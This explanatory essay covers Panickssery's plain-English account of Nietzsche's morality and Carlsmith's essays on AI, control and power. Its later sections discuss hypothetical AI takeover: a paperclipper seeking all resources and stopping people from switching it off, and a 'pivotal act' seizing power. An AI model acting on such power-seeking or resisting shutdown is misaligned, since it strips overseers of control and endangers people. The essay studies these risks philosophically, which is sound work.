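# "Nietzsche's Morality in Plain English" and Nietzsche in Joe Carlsmith's essays on AI

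## Who wrote the essay, and where Carlsmith discusses Nietzsche

"Nietzsche's Morality in Plain English" is a short essay about the moral philosophy of Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), a German philosopher known largely for his attacks on Christianity and conventional morality. Arjun Panickssery, not Joe Carlsmith, wrote the essay and published it in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discusses Nietzsche in his 2024 series of ten essays, "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", mainly in the third essay, "When 'yang' goes wrong".

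Panickssery wanted to state Nietzsche's moral theory as claims that a reader could accept or dispute. Carlsmith, who says he has not read much Nietzsche, discusses him as part of a larger inquiry into how much control anyone should want over the future.

### Authorship and date

The evidence that Panickssery wrote the essay comes from a later post, *Altruism and Vitalism Aren't Fellow Travelers* (Panickssery 2024). The post replied to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defined "vitalism", a Nietzschean view, as the effort to increase strength across a society and had argued that it diverges from altruism only in extreme cases. Panickssery objected that Nietzsche cared about the flourishing of the best kind of person, not the average vigour of a population, and quoted two passages from "Nietzsche's Morality in Plain English" in support. The quotations alone would show only that he agreed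 with the essay, but a reader, Alejandro Acelas, then recommended it in the comments as "Arjun's other post on the topic". Panickssery also published the reply on his own Substack, as *Altruism and Nietzscheanism Aren't Fellow Travelers*, again with the passages from the essay.

The essay dates from 2023, according to LessWrong's annual review, in which members vote on the best posts of an earlier year. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* covers posts written in 2023 and ranks the essay about 155th. That is outside the fifty that the site chose to display, but members wrote 6,264 posts that year and nominated only 662. The essay therefore came before Carlsmith's series, whose introduction was published on 2 January 2024. The order of publication does not show influence. Carlsmith thanks seven people by name in the introduction, but not Panickssery, and Panickssery's reply to Alexander does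 not mention Carlsmith.

Both men also work on AI. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, studies whether language models that grade texts give higher marks to their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery was then at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Carlsmith told a Stanford University class in October 2024 that he worked at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants in AI safety and other fields.

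### Nietzsche's late books

Nietzsche became a professor of classics at Basel at 24 and resigned in 1879 because of his health. He then wrote almost a book a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, the mature works begin after *Daybreak* (1881). The two that matter most for his view of morality are *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) and *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887).

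Nietzsche thought that the moral ideas that had developed with Christianity would lose their authority along with it and, more provocatively, that they had always been harmful. He considered it naive to expect, as most European intellectuals of his day did, that a secular justification of morality would replace the Christian one and preserve most of what people already believed.

The *Genealogy* is Nietzsche's fullest case for the second claim. In the first of its three treatises, he distinguished two ways of judging people. In the older way, which he found in Homeric Greece and Rome, "good" meant having the qualities of a ruling class, such as courage, and "bad" meant lacking them. Nobody thought everyone could be good in this sense, because being excellent meant standing above ordinary people. In the newer way, the main word is "evil", meaning conduct that hurts others, and "good" means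 concern for their welfare. Its rules apply to everyone, and everyone deserves equal consideration.

Nietzsche explained the change as a "slave revolt in morality". People who suffered under the nobles and could not strike back developed a lasting hatred, which he called *ressentiment*, and condemned their oppressors with a new concept, evil. Their revenge was complete once the nobles began to judge themselves by it. In the second treatise he partly explained how the nobles could come to do this, by tracing guilt to debt. In his account, creditors could demand compensation for a loss, people gradually extended this demand to every breach of a rule, and wrongdoers eventually came to punish themselves. In the third treatise he described how this self-punishment developed into the religious ideal of self-denial.

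Scholars still dispute the details, including how deliberate the slave revolt was supposed to be. Nietzsche quoted a long passage from Tertullian as an example of early Christian writing about damnation, and asked why a religion of love contained such vengeful outbursts. He also observed that moral indignation easily grows out of proportion to the wrong that caused it. Both observations make it plausible that moral condemnation can conceal a wish for revenge, but they are much weaker support for the claim that concern for others began as such a wish.

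Nietzsche's working life ended in January 1889, when he collapsed in Turin. His sister Elisabeth took control of his manuscripts and eventually published a selection from his notebooks as *The Will to Power*. In the *Genealogy*, he had mentioned plans for a book of that name, but her arrangement had little basis in his surviving plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also faults her editing for her anti-Semitism, which had greatly distressed Nietzsche. Because the book is her arrangement of notes he did not publish, its origin affects how much weight a reader should put on its more sweeping statements.

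### Will to power and moral anti-realism

Nietzsche published the idea of the will to power himself, in *Beyond Good and Evil*, so it does not depend on Elisabeth's compilation. The idea is that living things strive to grow, extend their force and master what resists them. He argued that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that staying alive is only one of the usual results. A person might master a rival, but might equally master a block of marble, a difficult piece of music or their own laziness. The idea therefore leaves open whether a conqueror or a composer is the better example of power, and interpreters of Nietzsche have disagreed about this.

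Readers also need to know about moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what anyone values. A moral realist thinks cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. An anti-realist denies that there is any such fact. She may still hate cruelty and work to prevent it, but she thinks her opposition rests on what she and others care about.

If Nietzsche is an anti-realist, he can say that ordinary morality has no authority beyond the people who hold it, but he must say the same of his own ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* accepts this consequence. It says that Nietzsche does not take his positive vision, or the parts of his critique that depend on it, to have any special standing as knowledge. His complaint that morality damages the best people can move only readers who already care about those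 people, or whom he can bring to care.

Carlsmith shares some of these views. In the third essay he describes himself as sceptical of moral realism, but he does not conclude that this does away with morality. In the seventh essay he discusses the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who argued in *The Abolition of Man* that anti-realists who try to shape the values of future people must be acting as tyrants. Carlsmith mostly disagrees, partly because he thinks anti-realists can remain committed to morality, and partly because creating one person instead of another is different from brainwashing somebody who already exists. He grants that Lewis had found a hard problem about influencing the values of others, including AI systems.

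### Carlsmith's series

The "AGI" in the series title stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Carlsmith opens the first essay with a very short argument that AGI is frightening because AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans. Carlsmith remarks that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," but concedes that the argument is far from airtight and offers it as an aid to intuition.

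The second species would be dangerous if alignment failed. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct acceptable to the people affected by it. The stock example of failure is the paperclipper, an AI that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. It need not hate anyone; it values only paperclips and has the power to act on that. The example combines alien values with overwhelming control, and Carlsmith is mostly interested in the control.

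In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how agents with different values should relate to one another and what ethics applies to seeking and sharing power, questions that predate computers. In the first essay, he commends gentleness towards beings unlike ourselves, whether animals, aliens or AIs. He illustrates the danger of this gentleness with Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, who lived among bears until one killed and ate him.

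Much of the series examines what Carlsmith calls deep atheism, a basic mistrust of both Nature and bare intelligence, meaning intelligence without any guarantee of good values. A deep atheist does not expect a mind to become kind merely by becoming smart. Carlsmith's chief example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did a great deal to make AI risk a public issue. Someone who trusts neither the natural course of events nor the minds that may come to direct it has a strong reason to seek control. Carlsmith calls this active, controlling attitude yang and its opposite, receptivity or letting go, yin. He worries that some arguments about AI risk lead people towards ever more yang. The third essay, which contains passages on Nietzsche, is about why people have learned to be wary of that.

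In the fifth essay he applies the same mistrust to humans. If a small error in a powerful AI's values could ruin the future, a small difference between two people's values might too. By that standard, hardly anyone would be safe to put in charge. Carlsmith does not insist that readers accept this reasoning in full. He takes from it that the danger from AI is largely a more intense form of a problem human societies already face, how to balance power among people who want different things, and that ethics and politics already contain much advice about it. In the sixth essay he groups that advice under the label niceness/liberalism/boundaries, meaning the norms that let agents with different values live together without one ruling the rest. He does not think these norms are enough to secure a good future.

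The series does not argue for giving up control. Its closing essay praises some kinds of yang so that readers do not overcorrect towards yin. It also distinguishes trusting the world from loving or revering it. Carlsmith thinks a person can still love or revere the world while fully acknowledging its horrors.

Carlsmith also says what the essays can't establish. They are philosophy, and he says that concrete predictions about AI matter more, because if advanced AI has a real chance of killing everyone, nobody needs a theory of yin and yang to be alarmed. He also asks readers not to judge the danger by what they think of Yudkowsky's philosophy, since religious believers, ecologists and people with no interest in philosophy can all want to prevent catastrophe. The same limits apply to his remarks on Nietzsche, which are about attitudes to power and don't change how likely disaster is.

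### Walter Kaufmann, to whom Carlsmith dedicated the series

Near the end of his introduction, Carlsmith wrote "Dedicated to Walter Kaufmann", without giving a reason. Kaufmann (1921–1980) was a German-born philosopher who taught at Princeton and translated most of Nietzsche's major books into English. His study *Nietzsche: Philosopher, Psychologist, Antichrist* (1950) did much to restore Nietzsche's reputation among English-speaking readers after the Nazis had claimed him as a forerunner.

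Kaufmann put the will to power at the centre of Nietzsche's thought and read it mainly as self-overcoming. On his account, people who dominate others often do so because they lack a better outlet, and the most powerful person is one who masters strong impulses and turns them to creative use, as Goethe did. Brian Leiter, a law professor at the University of Chicago and the most important influence on Panickssery's essay, reads Nietzsche as a naturalist, a philosopher who wants his account of human beings to be continuous with the sciences. On the reading Leiter defends, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Nietzsche attacks morality for its false beliefs about human agency and for the harm its norms do to the highest human beings. He implicitly judges norms by what they do for human excellence, a view called consequentialist perfectionism. Both interpreters reject the Nazi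 version of Nietzsche, and neither treats Elisabeth's book as a finished work. They disagree about how far people can shape themselves. Kaufmann's Nietzsche presents self-mastery as a task, while Leiter's believes that each person belongs to a psychological type that sets narrow limits on what he or she can become.

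## What the plain-English essay says Nietzsche believed

Panickssery opens his essay with the 1924 murder case of Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, whose lawyer, Clarence Darrow, put some of the blame for Leopold's thinking on universities and scholars of Nietzsche. The Nazis and many left-wing anarchists also claimed Nietzsche. More recently, the economist Tyler Cowen has reported that intellectuals outside the left are increasingly Nietzschean. Panickssery concludes that some of these people must be misreading Nietzsche, and tries to state a theory definite enough to check.

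### Leiter's rules for reading Nietzsche

Panickssery takes his method from Leiter's *Nietzsche on Morality* (2015; first published 2002). He relies on the books from *Daybreak* (1881) onwards and looks for philosophical claims even in the most obscure of them. He also avoids interpretations that depend on Nietzsche's unpublished notes, partly because he thinks the notes are low quality.

The most famous statement of the will to power, that the world is will to power "and nothing besides", closes the compilation of notes that Elisabeth published. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scholar Mazzino Montinari showed that Nietzsche had discarded this passage by the spring of 1887. Nietzsche seems to treat power as an objective measure of value only in the notes, so anyone who follows Leiter's rule about the notes has to look elsewhere for what Nietzsche valued.

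Leiter does cite the notes where he finds them "of a piece with the published work", a phrase from his reply to the philosopher Mark Alfano, *Alfano on Nietzsche's Doctrine of Types* (Leiter, 2013). Panickssery is no stricter in practice. When a reader on LessWrong challenged him, he answered with a line from the notes about a "tendency hostile to life". His answer doesn't depend much on that note, because Nietzsche made much the same complaint in the preface to the *Genealogy*.

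### Drives and types

According to Panickssery, Nietzsche thought that people's beliefs result from a struggle among unconscious drives, which are roughly dispositions to feel and react in particular ways. He also thought that conscious thought is "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies what people do without causing it. His best argument for this was that people don't choose when a thought comes to them. If so, whatever produces a person's thoughts must help explain what he does.

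That falls short of the full claim, since a thought that nobody chose could still cause an action. In the preface to his second edition, Leiter says that one scholar persuaded him that Nietzsche did not regard all conscious states as epiphenomenal, and that another later persuaded him that the first scholar was wrong.

Panickssery summarises what Leiter calls the doctrine of types as "everyone is some type of guy". On this view, a person's type limits the life he can lead and the beliefs he will hold, and people end up with the moral and philosophical views that favour their interests. Nietzsche compared a person's values to the fruit of a tree. To understand a philosopher's theory, he would ask what morality it served, and then what kind of person would need that morality.

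Scholars have disputed how fixed the types are. Alfano, in *An Enchanting Abundance of Types*, argued that neither Nietzsche's texts nor the psychological evidence supports unchangeable types, and that a person's type can change over a lifetime. Leiter conceded that his word "fixed" was ambiguous. He compared Nietzsche with Freud, who thought people kept their inborn drives for life but repressed, modified and redirected them. Alfano replied under the post that if Leiter had meant only this, they did not disagree. Panickssery's wording fits this milder view. He denies that Nietzsche was a strict determinist and says that environment and values can influence people within the limits of their type. The milder view is enough for the rest of the essay, because its argument depends on lasting differences between people, not on unchangeable character.

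### Three beliefs about people

Herd morality, as Panickssery uses the term, covers the general class of theories that go with ordinary morality. Nietzsche's most frequent targets were Christian morality and the moral philosophy of Kant. Following Leiter closely, Panickssery lists three factual claims that herd morality makes about people and that Nietzsche rejected:

- People have free will.
- The self is transparent enough for people to tell actions apart by their motives.
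- People are similar enough for one moral code to be in everyone's interest.

Morality needs free will because it holds people responsible for what they do. Nietzsche argued that to be ultimately responsible for an action, a person would have to have caused himself, independently of God, ancestors, chance and society. He compared this to pulling oneself out of a swamp by the hair. Many philosophers would answer that a person is responsible if he acts on desires he identifies with or responds to reasons. Nietzsche's psychology implies a reply. If conscious reasoning does not cause action, then a person's reasons precede his actions as a falling barometer precedes a storm, and they cannot make him responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this argument in full, but it depends on the claim that conscious thought is epiphenomenal.

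Nietzsche told his readers to give up the ideas of both free will and "un-free will". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Ethics*, some scholars therefore think he rejected the whole concept as incoherent, while others think he mainly objected to the psychological weakness that makes people want to believe in free will.

The transparent self matters because morality judges motives as well as deeds. A person who gives money out of kindness gets more credit than one who gives it to be admired. Nietzsche thought people know far too little about motives to make such judgments. In *Daybreak* he wrote that people can hardly name even their cruder drives, and know nothing of how strong these are or how they act on one another. If an action results from a struggle among these drives, the motive a person reports may have little to do with it. This is the most modern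 part of the theory, and it requires only that people are often wrong about why they act, not the stronger claim that consciousness causes nothing.

Morality makes the same demands of everyone, so it depends on people being similar. Nietzsche's counterexample was the Italian writer Cornaro, who recommended his own meagre diet as the way to a long and happy life. Nietzsche thought Cornaro had mixed up cause and effect. Cornaro ate little because his metabolism was extraordinarily slow, and he fell ill whenever he ate more. The diet that was good for him would have been bad for most other people. Panickssery generalizes that what is good for someone depends on his interests, and therefore on his type. The comparison is weak in one respect, because people can test a diet against a broadly shared idea of a healthy body, but they have no such shared idea of a good life.

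Refuting these three claims would not have satisfied Nietzsche. He said he did not object to "error as error" in morality. He also opposed utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much happiness as possible, even in forms that do not assume free will in the sense he attacked.

### The harm to the higher type

In Panickssery's view, Nietzsche's more basic charge is that herd morality harms the higher type for the benefit of the lowest. Nietzsche's favourite examples of the higher type were Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself. Such people are solitary and resilient, devote themselves to a single large project, revere themselves, and would willingly live their lives again. They also tend to treat others as means to their work or obstacles to it.

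Herd morality favours happiness, selflessness, equality and pity. Nietzsche thought great work required much of what these norms discourage, including self-absorption and suffering. He thought nobody had achieved anything great without suffering, though he did not regard it as good in itself. He may have generalised this view from his own illnesses, since the worst of them coincided with his most productive periods.

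Leiter raises a difficulty here that he calls the Harm Puzzle. A morality aimed at relieving suffering could easily make an exception for an artist whose work depends on suffering, so it is unclear why it should harm her. The answer is that Nietzsche was describing a moral culture, not the strict implications of a theory. A gifted young person who grows up hearing that suffering is bad and comfort is the goal will apply this to herself, and may spend her energy on feeling better instead of composing.

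The philosopher Philippa Foot objected that the world hardly suffers from too much pity and too little egoism. Nietzsche would have agreed about how people behave, since he thought egoistic actions had always been by far the most common. He complained that people *believe* too much in altruism, even while they fail to practise it, and that this belief misleads the few who might have done something great.

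This answer is coherent, but it turns the central charge into a factual claim about psychology, and neither Nietzsche nor Panickssery offers systematic evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has really explored the question. One could just as reasonably expect a more equal society to produce more Goethes, because fewer talented people would be poor. Nietzsche rejected that expectation, but examples of artists who suffered and flourished can't settle the question, because they leave out everyone whose talent was destroyed by suffering.

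### Why Nietzsche can offer only his taste

Nietzsche is an anti-realist, so he cannot claim that herd morality is objectively bad, even if it makes great artists rarer. Panickssery says Nietzsche would have to admit that he was defending his own evaluative taste.

Nietzsche's anti-realism about morality comes from his theory of psychology. If facts about a person's type fully explain his moral judgments, explaining them doesn't require moral facts, and Nietzsche saw no other reason to believe in such facts. The same reasoning applies to the word "higher". It may be a fact that herd morality holds Goethe back, but Goethe's being a higher type is not a fact of the same kind. Nietzsche seems to have accepted that his case rested on taste. In *The Gay Science* he wrote that "our taste", no longer "our reasons", now decided against Christianity.

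Foot tried to give Nietzsche a firmer basis by suggesting that he was appealing to the admiration nearly everyone feels for strong and independent people. But Nietzsche also thought that the weak invented morality to hold such people back, so he could not expect the weak to be troubled when it succeeded.

Hogan argues in *Vivisection and Moral Introspection in Nietzsche* that the appeal to taste conflicts with Nietzsche's rhetoric, and that values have an objective basis in the relation between a person's type and what is good for that person. Leiter once thought Nietzsche believed in objective facts about what is good for a particular person, but now calls that reading a mistake. Even if Hogan is right and Nietzsche could say that herd morality is objectively bad *for Goethe*, he would still need a reason why Goethe's good should count for more than the good of the people herd morality protects.

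### Schooling, taxes and public spending

Panickssery's exchange with Scott Alexander in August 2024 shows what this preference might mean in practice. In *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had argued that a morality devoted to "life, glory and strength" would ordinarily recommend much the same things as altruism, such as curing diseases and developing the economy. Panickssery replied that a vitalist who put the highest type of person first would disagree with an altruist even about ordinary policies.

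An altruist running a government with a fixed budget would spend the school money wherever it most increased happiness or reduced suffering, which might well mean on struggling pupils. Panickssery's vitalist would spend more of it on the most gifted children and offer them tax breaks when they grew up, because taxes force them to support other people and could limit their pursuit of their own obsessions. The vitalist could pay for this by giving the poor and the sick a lower priority. Panickssery notes that most US federal spending goes on social services and insurance for the sick, the poor and the elderly, so there would be plenty of money to redirect.

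Panickssery adds that a vitalist might do the reverse and keep geniuses poor and isolated, so that they do not become decadent and stop producing art. This concession damages the theory, because a goal that can justify both a tax break and enforced poverty gives a government very little guidance until someone finds out what helps geniuses work.

One reader asked why paying taxes like everybody else should hurt people who are supposed to be so great. Another, from a middle-income country, argued that economic development and better health let many more talented people realise their potential, so over a long enough period there is no conflict. Panickssery had already allowed for some agreement of this kind, but only if an altruist could show on factual grounds that a few people advance humanity and the rest get in the way. The reader's point is more promising because it requires only that nobody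 can tell in advance where the next genius will be born.

None of these policies comes from Nietzsche. He had no systematic views about the state and wrote for individuals he hoped to free from a false belief about what was good for them. His lack of a political programme also helps answer the question Panickssery began with. Citing Allan Bloom's *The Closing of the American Mind* (1987), Panickssery suggests that very different ideologies can absorb the kind of life Nietzsche admired because it is so attractive.

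### Objections from readers

One reader on LessWrong found the summary useful but worried that it reduced a worldview to a set of claims about that worldview. This reader thought Nietzsche's style conveys his ideas much as the word "bell" evokes the sound of a bell. Leiter had answered a similar complaint in the first edition of his book. He observed that scholars of Yeats do not write in verse, and that a commentator can state an author's meaning clearly while paying attention to the author's style. This is a good defence of Panickssery's project, but the objection is still partly right. On Leiter's own reading, Nietzsche doubted that arguments change anyone's values and wrote violently to affect his readers in some other way. A plain summary can report his beliefs, but it cannot affect readers in the way he intended.

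Another reader said that the essay had missed the central symbol of Nietzsche's new values, the overman, or *Übermensch*, a future human being who would rejoice at the thought of eternal return, the endless repetition of every event. Panickssery replied that the overman appears as an ideal only in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* and that real people such as Goethe are a better guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that the ideal is confined to that book, apart from a brief later mention in *Ecce Homo*. But a full account of the higher type should include eternal return, because Nietzsche used it in *Beyond Good and Evil* to describe his ideal, a person who wants everything that has happened to happen again. It can serve as a test of someone's attitude to life even if Nietzsche never believed that events literally repeat.

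Panickssery was most confident in answering a reader who said that herd morality harms humanity as a whole. He said that when Nietzsche called morality hostile to "life", he meant the life of the higher type, and that Nietzsche did not consider its effects on anyone else. Panickssery accepted that there was an indirect harm, because Nietzsche thought great art made existence worth its suffering. The reader was not persuaded, and compared great men to apples and society to the tree, arguing that Nietzsche must have realised that harming the tree was a bad idea.

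The first part of Panickssery's answer is well supported, since Nietzsche showed contempt for most forms of human life. But he also feared nihilism, the loss of any sense of meaning in life, and in the preface to the *Genealogy* he called the morality of compassion a great danger to mankind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this danger as perhaps his main objection to morality. It also says he believed that only the higher types can avert it, which brings the two readings closer together. Panickssery is probably right that Nietzsche did not care how comfortable ordinary people were, but it is much less clear that he did not care what became of humanity.

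The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a more hostile objection to Nietzsche's admirers in general. He argued that "slave morality" is merely a rude name for ordinary morality, and that people who reject it are rejecting the idea that they should care about others. Alexander replied in *Matt Yglesias Considered As The Nietzschean Superman*, on Astral Codex Ten, where he called his argument a riff on Nietzsche and not a guide to him. He described slave morality as pressure on people to make themselves smaller. His examples included the goals of never offending anyone and needing fewer things. The writer Ozy Brennan had pointed out that a corpse achieves such goals better than any living person. Someone can reject these goals and still want to help others.

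Alexander was dissatisfied with his own attempt to combine the two moralities. He wanted to condemn the influencer Andrew Tate, who was rich and strong and faced charges of sexual assault, and no amount of strength seemed to him to make up for the cruelty. In a later post, *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche*, Alexander considered a reader's suggestion that the real contrast is between choosing one's own values and borrowing the herd's, and asked where a person's own values come from. Under the doctrine of types, they grow out of the person's constitution, but they won't necessarily be kind.

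On Panickssery's reading, Bentham's Bulldog is partly right. Nietzsche did not want everyone to become cruel, and he was content for the herd to keep its morality. But he denied that concern for others has any authority over the higher type, and Alexander's gentler version leaves this out.

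## Carlsmith on Nietzsche and the suspicion of power

In *When yang goes wrong*, published on 8 January 2024, Carlsmith came to Nietzsche through a puzzle about AI. People who fear that an AI will take over the world often want humans, or an AI that shares human values, to hold that power instead. Carlsmith asked whether these people could condemn the AI for seeking power without condemning themselves.

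### How mistrust leads to control

In the second essay of the series, Carlsmith calls the rejection of an all-powerful and perfectly good God "shallow atheism". A deep atheist also stops trusting what other people rely on in God's place, such as parents, teachers, traditions and the balance of nature. Yudkowsky, whose parents were Orthodox Jews, has written that people do not start growing as rationalists until they lose their trust in the sanity of those around them. He also ridiculed biologists who had hoped that predators would evolve to breed less to preserve their prey. He cited an experiment in which, he said, beetles selected for small populations took to eating eggs and larvae instead. Carlsmith did not find that result in the paper Yudkowsky cited, but there are plenty of other examples in nature, such as wasps whose larvae eat their way out of living caterpillars.

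Letting go makes sense only for someone who trusts whatever will take over. In his Stanford lecture, Carlsmith used a simple picture to explain why a deep atheist lacks that trust. Of all the possible arrangements of the matter in a room, a few contain happy people, a few contain suffering people, and nearly all are a worthless jumble. A good arrangement is therefore unlikely unless somebody steers towards it. Other minds could do the steering, but their values may differ from one's own, and a chess program does not start helping the meek as it gets better at chess. The reasoning ends with each agent wanting control for itself. Carlsmith called the intuition about arrangements hazy and said it was not an airtight argument.

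The reasoning also depends on evidence about particular cases. Carlsmith points out that nobody can rule out in advance that the world is terrible, but that this possibility alone doesn't justify constant vigilance, which is tiring and uses up resources. A careful reasoner could examine her parents and her civilisation and find that they deserve her trust, though Yudkowsky examined his and concluded that they did not.

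A deep atheist might still hope that competition would produce good results, as free markets are supposed to do. Scott Alexander, who later debated vitalism with Panickssery, argued against this hope in his essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is his name for uncoordinated competition. Winners gain power, and competitors who sacrifice something good for more power are more likely to win, so those who refuse gradually lose. Alexander proposed to "install a Gardener over the entire universe", an authority strong enough to end the competition and protect what humans value. He acknowledged that such central control risks producing another Stalin.

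Yudkowsky's proposal runs a similar risk. He thinks someone must use AI to perform a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. His example was burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He added that he did not advocate this and meant only to indicate roughly how much power the task would take. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

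Carlsmith does not rule out strong central authority. He complains that people often argue about it based on mood when the answer depends on facts, such as how badly good conduct fares in competition and how well very intelligent agents would cooperate. He thinks that building bioweapons in a basement should be illegal and that governments may regulate nuclear weapons. He would accept the same treatment of AI if the same reasons apply. In the essay, he asks whether deep atheism by itself pushes people towards wanting to rule everything, before anyone has identified an emergency that requires it.

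### What is wrong with the paperclipper

In Carlsmith's simplified version of the picture behind these arguments, each agent has a "heart", meaning its values, and some amount of power, which includes its intelligence. Agents with different hearts compete for power. They fight, trade and sometimes merge, and many die. None is objectively right. Eventually one agent or alliance may win and use the resources of whole galaxies as it likes.

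In this picture, almost every capable agent seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. The paperclipper needs matter and energy to make paperclips, and it needs to stop people from switching it off. Somebody who wants the galaxies full of happy children needs matter and energy too. Yudkowsky has said he would like to "eat the galaxies" to fill them with conscious beings who look around them with wonder.

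If every sufficiently capable agent is greedy, relentless and bent on ruling the universe, people who call the paperclipper evil for having these traits are open to the same charge. The only objection left is then that the paperclipper wants the wrong things or, as Carlsmith puts it, that "the wrong voraciousness won".

The argument depends on the simplified picture, and Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt it. An agent that gets less and less satisfaction from each extra resource has little reason to fight for all of them. An agent with a deadline cares about power only until then, although it could still build a successor that has no deadline. He also distinguishes a person who would accept great power if they could get it without doing anything wrong from a person who is actively trying to become dictator. Even Yudkowsky agrees that agents without these tendencies are possible in principle,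 though he considers them unnatural. Carlsmith thinks the claim that AIs will converge on dangerous forms of power-seeking is one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, and that the chance it is false is an important source of hope. He still considers the risk disturbingly high.

These doubts restore part of the ordinary complaint. A woman who would take power only if she could get it without hurting anyone differs from the paperclipper in how she acts as well as in what she wants. The simplified picture leaves out the difference in how they act because it describes agents only by their goals and strength. Carlsmith says in his introduction to the series that he is less concerned with Yudkowsky's own views than with an abstract story that Yudkowsky's writings often express, and the puzzle about the paperclipper belongs to that story.

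### Why people distrust power

Most people are wary of someone who seeks power, even before they know what that person wants it for. Carlsmith observes that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, run into this wariness as they become more ambitious. Their answer, that they want to do good, reassures few people. Carlsmith believes that most effective altruists are sincere, but adds that sincerity can also be frightening.

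Carlsmith gives several explanations for the distrust. Many people want power or status for its own sake, so a promise to use power for good may be false. People have also learned from long histories of oppression, exclusion and corruption, and especially from Stalin. Partly in response, they developed traditions of individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances. Carlsmith also suggests an older cause in a footnote, which he credits to a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. Early human groups may have killed their power-seeking bullies and so removed them from the gene pool.

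Attempts at control have failed in less violent ways as well, as when people tried to plan an economy, design a perfect city or fix a partner. These failures taught people humility, because the planners knew too little or were too weak. But some admirers of advanced technology expect a future where neither limit applies and even the planned economy might work. The usual reason for deferring to a better leader would weaken too. Carlsmith imagines someone who would have stepped aside for Abraham Lincoln because Lincoln was wiser. If both could raise their own intelligence and wisdom as far as they liked, they would differ only in their values, and each would probably trust his own.

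Carlsmith then considers a simpler explanation, which applies even when Bob is a paperclipper with no human psychology. People may like having power themselves but dislike others having it. A general suspicion of power would then be the sum of many self-interested suspicions. Carlsmith connects this idea with Nietzsche, who asked whether such motives helped form Western morality. In Carlsmith's view, Nietzsche was partly trying to restore power's good reputation.

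Carlsmith's explanation is broader than the slave revolt in the *Genealogy* because it doesn't require anyone to be weak or resentful. A duke has the same reason to dislike a rival duke's power. The suggestion about bullies reverses one part of Nietzsche's story, since it requires that the many could strike back, and did. If that is right, some of the suspicion of power comes from successful resistance rather than from a new morality invented as a substitute for resistance.

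It is hard to test whether self-interest fully explains the suspicion of power. People sometimes support limits on power that their own side holds, which looks like evidence against this explanation, but they may expect to be out of power one day. Carlsmith does not try to settle the question, and presents self-interest as one of several sources of the suspicion. Even if self-interest explained all of it, that would not show that the suspicion is mistaken, because people without power really are in danger from those who have it.

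### The two passages from Nietzsche

Carlsmith admits he hasn't read "a ton of Nietzsche". He claims only that the simplified picture of agents competing for power resembles Nietzsche's views, calling it "pretty non-zero on the Nietzsche scale", and supports this with two quotations.

In the first passage, from *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche says that every body "strives to become master over all space" and to push back whatever resists it. When it meets other bodies doing the same, it comes to an arrangement with those sufficiently related to it, and together they "conspire together for power". This closely resembles Carlsmith's summary, in which hearts fight, trade and merge.

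The second passage comes from *Beyond Good and Evil*, where Nietzsche says that even a body whose members treat one another as equals must try to grow, spread, seize and become predominant. It does so because it is alive and "life simply is will to power", not out of morality or immorality. So a group can keep peace among its members and still try to expand at the expense of outsiders. The passage fits a worry about people who treat one another fairly and want humanity to take the galaxies.

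The first quotation is weaker evidence about Nietzsche because it comes from the unpublished notes, which Leiter's method sets aside. The comparison still works without it, since Nietzsche published the second passage himself, but it loses some of its best details. Only the note describes rivals making alliances and applies to every body, living or not. The published passage is about life, so a reader who wants to apply Nietzsche's idea to a paperclipper, which is a machine, has to rely on the note or argue that the machine is relevantly like a living thing.

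### Where Yudkowsky differs from Nietzsche

Carlsmith says that "Yudkowsky is no Nietzsche". Yudkowsky wants people to be comfortable with a will to power that ethics constrains. His interest in power is instrumental, meaning he wants humans to have it because they cannot protect what they care about without it. Someone with a terminal interest in power would want it even if it brought nothing else. Yudkowsky also doesn't share the view Nietzsche expresses in the second quotation, that seeking power is the same as being alive, which Carlsmith considers a mistake.

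The difference affects when an agent would stop seeking power. Somebody who wants power only to keep children safe doesn't need more once they are safe, while somebody who wants power for itself always has a reason to get more. In practice, this difference may not last. Carlsmith mentions the worry, which he associates with Alexander, that competition eventually favours agents who want power for its own sake, because they never give any of it up for something else. Yudkowsky could then be right that most agents start out wanting power as a means, and the survivors could still resemble Nietzsche's description.

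### Worshipping strength

For a view closer to Nietzsche's on these points, Carlsmith turns to the accelerationists, who want technology and capitalism to advance faster. Many of them are moderates who think growth is generally good, doubt that AI will kill everyone, or trust decisions made by many people more than plans made by a few. The British philosopher Nick Land is much more extreme. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes that "Capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could." His collection *Fanged Noumena* begins with early, radical rereadings of Nietzsche, Heidegger, Kant and Bataille.

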